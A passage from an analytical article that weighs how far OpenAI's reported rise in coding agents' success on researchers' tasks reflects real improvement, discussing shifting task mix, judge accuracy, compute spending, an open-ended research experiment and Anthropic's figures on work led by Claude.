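Such changes could bias the trend in either direction. As agents improve, people trust them with harder work, which lowers the success rate and hides progress. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but the four-hour tasks people assign can still become harder in other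 ways.

People also learn what agents are good at and give them more of that work, which raises the success rate without any improvement in the models. OpenAI's September report provides some evidence of this. Researchers' use of agents grew in every category between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs. These closely match the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November. However, OpenAI measured that growth in tokens, and a long monitoring session may use many tokens while counting as one task.

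A change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Success rates ranged from 25% for inference coding to 79% for monitoring, a difference of 54 points. If neither rate improved, monitoring would have to replace inference coding in 43% of all tasks to raise the average by 23 points. Most kinds of work have closer success rates, so a shift between them would have to be larger. Choosing easier requests within each kind of work could also have raised the average, and the published rates can't rule that out.

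OpenAI could settle much of this by saving a sample of March's requests, with the files as they were at the time, and giving them to October's agents. People who know the work should then check some of the results. If OpenAI's judge overrates newer agents' work, as the AI judge tested on the Remote Labor Index did, the rise from 23% to 46% overstates their improvement. TechRadar reports that work that agents seem to have finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to fix.

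More computation probably contributed as well. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used over $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. OpenAI attributes increases like this to several causes, including more activity, more expensive models and changes to the scaffold. It is unclear how much of the extra spending went into each task. A company with a smaller budget might see slower progress from the same models.

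### One company's research

OpenAI's staff build the agents they use and can fix a tool that gets in an agent's way, advantages that a bank or law firm doesn't have. But some of their work is unusually difficult, so success rates elsewhere could be higher or lower. The data don't cover any of the legal, financial or design work in the other benchmarks.

They also leave out much of what makes research hard. Because OpenAI excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, its sample favours work that can be checked, the same bias that Naam criticises in benchmarks. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents produced. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment on that missing part, in which researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The papers' original authors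 rejected both of the agents' attempts. The agents had some promising ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor data, and they stopped with over half of their budget for model use unspent. The experiment covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, OpenAI's success rates would not reflect this kind of poor judgement.

Anthropic's figures from its own research show an even steeper rise, but they measure the share of work Claude leads, not how often it succeeds. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Some of the ratings behind the figure come from Claude itself. The share can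 also rise because the company delegates more, even if its agents fail as often as before.
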